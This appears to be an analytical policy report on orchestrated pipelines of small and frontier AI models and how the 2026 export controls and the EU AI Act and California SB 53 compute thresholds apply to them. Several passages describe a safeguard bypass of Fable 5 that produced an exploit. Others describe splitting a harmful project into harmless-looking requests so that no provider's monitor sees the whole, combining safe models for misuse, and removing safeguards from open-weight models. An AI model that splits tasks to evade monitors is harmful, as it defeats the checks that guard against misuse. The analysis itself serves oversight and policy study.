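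OpenAI and Anthropic contractually forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. It may be hard to tell when a specialist model counts as competing. A small model that processes one company's invoices hardly competes with Claude, but an orchestrator trained on thousands of Claude's plans might. The six-step procedure in NVIDIA's position paper starts from a large model's logged answers, so a developer who follows it with a closed model should check that model's terms first.

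Terms that restrict training on a model's outputs are easier to enforce before training than after it. A provider may notice an account that sends an unusual number of similar requests and can close it, but it can't recall a small model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A developer can also avoid these restrictions by training on the outputs of an open-weight model whose licence allows it, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 does. The small model then inherits the open-weight model's skills, but also its lag behind frontier models.

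### A mixed team leaves the competence with the provider

The orchestrator of a mixed team is as easy to copy as any other small model. Orchestrator-8B compresses to about 4 gigabytes, and the parameters that Xu and colleagues trained for TRINITY would fit in 40 kilobytes. But neither includes GPT-5, and Orchestrator-8B did much worse on HLE when Su and colleagues gave it a pool of weaker models.

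The company that runs the stronger model sets its price, and can inspect requests and refuse some of them. With Fable 5, for example, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that its staff could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A provider can also withdraw the model altogether, as a government made Anthropic do in June 2026.

### The export controls of June 2026

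Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter.

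The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as requests arrived, so the rule shut out Americans too.

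The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic also reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. If so, the order withheld little that a determined user couldn't find elsewhere. But Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* discussed it.

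On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the lifting of the controls, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, on 1 July, while Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of US organisations.

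In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Fable passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so even this frontier model now works inside a small pipeline. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and quicker reports of serious misuse.

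Later US rules have concentrated on hardware. On 15 November the department's export-control bureau announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, not to models (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It took effect on 19 November. These companies may now find it harder to rent servers for a huge open-weight model, but the rule does not affect small models already running on their own computers.

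### Does Fugu avoid the risk of export controls?

Sakana AI launched Fugu in the same month as the order and advertised it as a way to deliver "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The company argued that relying on a single company's models had become a danger for organisations and whole countries. It said Fugu could replace any model in its pool and would send work to another provider if one restricted access.

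The claim holds for the order that prompted it, because Fugu's pool contained neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 and so lost nothing when they were withdrawn. Sakana AI reports that Fugu outperformed Fable 5 and an earlier Mythos model on some tests of scientific reasoning. For those tasks, a customer who had lost Fable 5 could have switched to Fugu.

But the three worker models Sakana AI names, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all belong to American companies. The US government could send each company a letter like the one Anthropic received. In that letter, the government treated remote use by any foreign person as an export, which would cover a Japanese company calling a model in California. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

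A pool protects its users better against separate failures than against one that affects every provider at once. Suppose each of three providers has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. If half of each provider's risk comes from a single US rule that would stop all of them together, the chance is at least 5%. Adding an open-weight model that Sakana AI runs on its own servers would lower that figure, but adding a fourth American provider would hardly change it.

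Losing only one provider could also hurt performance, since "swappable" means only that the system keeps running after a swap. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and the next best of the three named models scored 58.6%, so without Opus, Fugu would have had to fall back on a much weaker model for software repairs. Losing Opus would have mattered far less on GPQA Diamond, where Gemini was the strongest.

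Fugu also has its own restrictions. WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Fugu Ultra?* reports that the service was unavailable in the European Union and the rest of the European Economic Area while Sakana AI dealt with data-protection rules. Customers of the basic version could exclude particular models from the pool, for instance to meet compliance requirements, but Fugu Ultra's pool was fixed. Sakana AI can also enforce its own *Usage Policy* (2026) in addition to the model providers' rules.

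More accurately, Fugu reduced its customers' dependence on any one American developer. The later versions, with more open-weight models in the pool, come closer to the original claim. How close depends on how well they would perform with only those models, which Sakana AI has not published.

### Wider access, and fewer places to notice misuse

Supporters of both designs expect them to spread power more widely. Belcak and colleagues argue that when more organisations can afford to build and adapt models, agents will reflect a wider range of needs, competition will increase, and systems will be less likely to all share the same biases. Sakana AI suggests, more speculatively, that learning to combine existing models could spread the benefits of frontier AI beyond the companies and regions able to train the largest models.

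The case for small models is strongest when a pipeline uses no large ones, because a clinic or law firm can then keep its files private and avoid a supplier's price rises. An RTX 5090 graphics card at $2,500 costs about as much as 94 tasks with Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, so a heavy user could quickly recover the price of the card on work that a small model does well. Many people can't afford the card, but a modest laptop can run a smaller model.

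Mixed teams give weaker access. They make frontier models cheaper to use, and an orchestrator that can switch suppliers encourages them to compete, but customers still need accounts with those suppliers. Nielsen and colleagues remarked that the Conductor's dependence on expensive models could widen economic divides, since people who can pay for the best workers will get the best results from the same free coordinator. Mixed teams also offer little privacy. Under Sakana AI's *Privacy Policy*, the company may pass personal data to outside service providers and, subject to opt-out settings, use customers' data to improve its models.

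The same independence leaves fewer opportunities to notice misuse. A provider can screen each request, look for patterns over weeks and close an account. Nobody does this for a model on a private computer, and its owner can remove the developer's safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that the safeguards of open models are easy to bypass for this reason. A large open-weight model usually runs on rented servers, whose owner might respond to a complaint, but a team of small models on a home computer has no outside host.

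Mixed teams keep the provider's checks but may weaken them. If an orchestrator splits a harmful project into ordinary-looking requests and sends them to different companies, each company sees only a fragment. With Fugu, Sakana AI can see the whole request, so it can act as an additional check. If users run the orchestrator themselves, each company may see only its own part.

It is uncertain how much such checks achieve. If Anthropic is right about Kimi K2.7, the abilities at issue in June were already available to anyone with enough hardware, and the order mostly inconvenienced legitimate users. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a defence that stops one attack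 can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replied that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a criminal group can.

Controlling access is most useful for abilities that only frontier models have. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to defenders first, which gave them time to find and repair weaknesses before others had a comparable model. That head start lasts until open-weight models catch up, which takes 4 to 7 months by AISI's figures. Teams made up only of small models currently do little to shorten it, because large open-weight models reach the same abilities first.

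## How rules written for single models apply to pipelines

Under some laws, models trained with the most computation get the most scrutiny. Developers can estimate training computation fairly easily, and the most capable models have usually needed a lot of it. But connecting models takes little or no training, so a pipeline can gain abilities that this measure doesn't capture. A pipeline of small models falls well below the thresholds meant for frontier models. If a pipeline combines small models with a frontier model, the law already covers the frontier model, but not necessarily what the pipeline can do with it.

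### Models and systems in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A system is one or more models plus the software and interface that let people use them. The invoice pipeline is therefore one system containing several models.

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as one if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The model's provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of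 the training data.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm arising from the abilities of the most advanced models. The provider must also evaluate such a model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

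California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the law applies to developers that trained, or started training, a model above that threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

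### Adding up a small team's training

Suppose the invoice team consists of an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters and five specialists, each a fine-tuned copy of the same model. For most language models, the Commission estimates training computation as

*C* ≈ 6*PD*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Two of the Commission's own examples are small models trained on 36 trillion tokens. With that much text, the 8-billion-parameter model would take 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion operations, or about 1.73 × 10²⁴.

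Fine-tuning all five specialists adds less than 0.01% to the total training compute. Belcak and colleagues suggest up to 100,000 examples for a specialist. At 5,000 tokens per example, that comes to at most 500 million tokens and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per specialist.

| What the total includes | Operations | Share of EU threshold (10²⁵) | Share of California threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8B orchestrator | 1.73 × 10²⁴ | 17% | 1.7% |
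| The orchestrator and five fine-tuned copies | 1.73 × 10²⁴ | 17% | 1.7% |
| Six 8B models, each trained from scratch | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 104% | 10% |

The EU threshold applies to each model separately, and six models trained from scratch each reach only 17% of it. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion training tokens to cross it alone. If the Commission added the six models together, they would just cross the threshold, by an amount well within the 30% error that it accepts in such estimates.

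The small models still have to follow the basic rules for general-purpose models. Training even a model with 600 million parameters, the size of TRINITY's coordinator, on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10²³ operations. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

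A specialist model may not count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. One of the European Commission's examples is a model that only transcribes speech. But a language model fine-tuned on invoices probably keeps many of its other abilities, and the Commission says on a question-and-answer page that a model modified for a specific task can still be general-purpose.

### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

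A company that fine-tunes someone else's model rarely becomes its provider. The Commission usually treats the company as one only if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that limit would be 5.8 × 10²³ operations, about 24,000 times the computation needed to fine-tune one invoice specialist. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, the limit for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ operations, still about 1,400 times what is needed for the specialist.

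NVIDIA probably stayed far below the limit when it trained Orchestrator-8B from Qwen3-8B. The Commission also allows developers to estimate computation from their hardware by multiplying the number of processors, the time in seconds, the peak speed and the share of that speed used. In one example, it assumes H100 processors with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At this rate, NVIDIA's 16 processors would take more than two years to reach the limit of a third of the base model's total, assuming that model was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

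The one-third rule is meant to identify modifications that significantly change what a model can do or the risks it poses. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifications that meet the rule's threshold as exceptional. The rule can miss large changes in a pipeline because they can happen without training. In ToolOrchestra, most of Qwen3-8B's improvement came from access to other models, before any training.

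The rules for combined models depend on how the developer combines them. If a developer merges the parameters of several models into one, the Commission adds up the computation that went into all of them. Merging six separately trained 8B models would therefore produce a model above the systemic-risk threshold, while the same six models exchanging messages would each stay below it. This distinction is easy to apply, but it doesn't reliably reflect capability, because the merged model might perform worse than the six models working together.

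Distillation makes training computation a less reliable measure of ability, because a small model can acquire some of a frontier model's skills while its official total hardly changes. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the larger model from which a small one learns. When it assesses systemic risk, it does count the computation used to generate private training data, including discarded examples. If a trillion-parameter model generated the invoice specialist's 500 million training tokens, using about two operations per parameter for each token, this would take 10²¹ operations. That is far more than the fine-tuning itself but less than 0.1% of the base model's total.

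The current debate about the EU threshold mostly concerns large models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update because tens of models would soon exceed 10²⁵ operations. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had made a review one of its priorities for the year. Raising the threshold would exclude models that are no longer exceptional, but it would also leave pipelines of small models even further below the limit.

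### A team that can call a frontier model

Suppose the orchestrator can also call a frontier model whose training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations. That model exceeds both thresholds on its own, and adding the small team's training would raise the total by less than 1%. The frontier model's developer has duties under both laws, whether or not anyone puts the model in a pipeline.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that integrates someone else's model into a product may be the provider of the resulting system, but it doesn't become the model's provider just by calling it. The frontier developer therefore remains responsible for its model, while the company that builds the pipeline is normally responsible for the system, under rules that depend mostly on how the system is used. The model rules don't clearly require either company to measure what the combination can do.

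As an exception, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from the distribution and use of its model, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. A small company building a pipeline could therefore take on the duties for a model with systemic risk even if it trained no model itself.

The European Commission has some room to act on an orchestrator that is more dangerous than its size suggests. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk. But Orchestrator-8B's scores depend mostly on the models it calls, and it is unclear from the page whether those models' abilities would count as the orchestrator's. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

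### Rules that follow the use

The rules for systems apply to pipelines more naturally, because they don't depend on the number or size of the models a system contains. A pipeline of small models that ranks job applicants would be a high-risk system, with additional requirements from December 2027, while one that checks invoices probably would not be high-risk.

A pipeline's narrow purpose can be a legal advantage over a general agent. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance from the European Commission under which a system's intended purpose depends largely on how its provider describes it. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. A pipeline sold only for checking invoices avoids this problem, while the provider of a general agent would have to state clearly which uses it rules out.

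Mayer Brown reports that guidelines the Commission adopted in July 2026 also require agents that deal with people to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If the invoice pipeline emails suppliers about overcharges, its messages should include this information whichever model writes them.

The AI Act does not formally define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a 2026 legal analysis, argues that the existing rules already address agents' risks in principle, but that multi-step planning and tool calls make some of those risks worse. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, took a similar view of the Act's coverage.

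Which regulator supervises a pipeline can also depend on whether the same company provides the pipeline and its models. According to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission's AI Office enforces the transparency rules and bans on harmful practices when one company provides both the system and its general-purpose model. National authorities handle most other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise OpenAI's own agents, while a national authority would usually supervise a pipeline that another company built from OpenAI's models.

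### Testing a model with its tools

Developers of the largest models can follow a voluntary EU code of practice, which the Commission presents as a practical way to comply. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But the Commission says these providers must also consider how autonomously a model can act and how people might use it in agents, so testing the model only on isolated questions would not be enough.

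The difference can be large, as Gemini 3 Flash's much higher GAIA score in AOrchestra showed. An evaluator who tested the model only in a simple loop would have seriously underestimated what it could help to do. A model's developer can try several harnesses before release, but can't test every combination of models that customers might use. Ten models can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and an eleventh model adds another 1,023.

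Official testing still centres on individual models. The British and American institutes that examined GLM-5.2 published judgements of that model, which are of little use for assessing a pipeline that includes it. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft EU rules on how the Commission would evaluate general-purpose models, with help from independent experts. The AI Office has also invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents, so its approach may broaden. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models.

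### Are narrow parts easier to inspect?

Some researchers think pipelines would be easier to oversee than large general models. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposed "expert orchestration", in which routers work alongside judge models that assess qualities such as accuracy, legality and bias. Users could decide which qualities matter most for a request. Someone with a legal question, for example, could see that it had gone to a specialist legal model.

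The first argument for the safety of pipelines is that specialist models are easier to test. A specialist receives fewer kinds of input than a general model, and its correct outputs are often easier to define. Experts in the field can check it, and developers can repair or replace it without changing the other models. By contrast, training a general model to fix one fault can make it worse at something else.

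Quirke and colleagues also argue that dividing a task creates natural places to monitor it. A supervisor model could review the plan before any work starts, and each worker would control only a small part of the task. In the invoice example, the company could block the model that reads contracts from using email, and the model that writes to suppliers from using the payment system. Ordinary software could enforce these limits regardless of what the models output.

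The household system provides some evidence for this view. Testing one kind of call at a time revealed that the small models issued commands for missing devices, whereas a test of the whole system might have shown only that some requests failed. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* describes a way to make coordination easier to study. Its orchestrator uses one module to represent how the experts' outputs relate and another to choose an expert, so researchers can analyse its choices separately from the experts' reasoning.

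However, the evidence in *Beyond Monoliths* mostly concerns the cost and quality of answers. Quirke and colleagues did not test whether inspectors find more dangerous behaviour in a pipeline than in a single model. Six of the ten researchers worked at Martian, a company that develops routers. The team also acknowledged that a few companies might come to control orchestration, which would undermine its hope of a more open market.

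Modeling the judges on a jury relies on the judges making different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time. Quirke and colleagues expect many specialists to come from the same few foundation models, so judges built that way may make the same mistakes.

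### Dangers that tests of each part miss

A pipeline can also do harm that none of its models could do alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal proof using only three capabilities, where having the first two together makes a forbidden third possible. In the invoice team, one worker can read suppliers' bank details but can't contact anyone outside the company, while another can send emails but can't access the details. Neither can leak the details alone, but the team can if the first worker passes them to the second.

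A diagram of this danger needs a connection that becomes active only when reading and sending are both present. Separate arrows from reading to leaking and from sending to leaking would wrongly imply that either capability alone is enough to cause a leak.

The proof shows that checking the parts alone can't guarantee that a pipeline is safe. It doesn't show that pipelines are usually dangerous or impossible to make safe. In the example, the company could list what its workers can do together and stop bank details from reaching the worker that sends email. But the list has to be complete, and a general model's abilities are much harder to list than a program's permissions.

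*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows why a list of approved agents can't solve the problem either. For example, planner A might be dangerous with worker A but safe with worker B, while planner B is dangerous with worker B but safe with worker A. A list that permits both safe pairs must include all four agents, so it also permits the dangerous pairs. It can block those pairs only by banning some agents that are harmless in other teams. A regulator would have to approve combinations instead.

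Monitoring has a similar limit. When one agent makes two requests that are harmless separately but dangerous together, its monitor can see both, although it may not recognise the danger. If the requests are split between two agents and each monitor sees only its own agent, neither monitor has enough information to detect the danger. The monitoring points that Quirke and colleagues value therefore help most when someone can examine them together. A company running a pipeline on its own computers can do this, but a frontier developer that receives only some of the requests can't.

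*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) tested models that differed in capability and in how much they were trained to refuse harmful requests. It found in experiments that combining them could enable misuse even when each model was safe by itself. This matters most for mixed teams, which may pair a capable model that often refuses with a weaker one that rarely does. Because every new model creates new combinations, the study recommends that developers keep reassessing models after release.

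Harm can also arise without anyone intending it. In a policy brief for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, Nugteren cites a market crash in which trading algorithms temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, although no individual system malfunctioned. Those algorithms had many separate owners. A pipeline with one owner is easier to test as a whole, and such tests can also reveal ordinary faults, like the broken software function in the household system.

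Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should move towards the orchestration layer, the part of a system that coordinates its agents. For a hosted service such as Fugu, a regulator could ask Sakana AI to test the coordinator with its actual pool of models and record what they exchange. This would be much harder to enforce for models that run on someone's own computer, but the requirement could at least apply to companies that sell the finished system.
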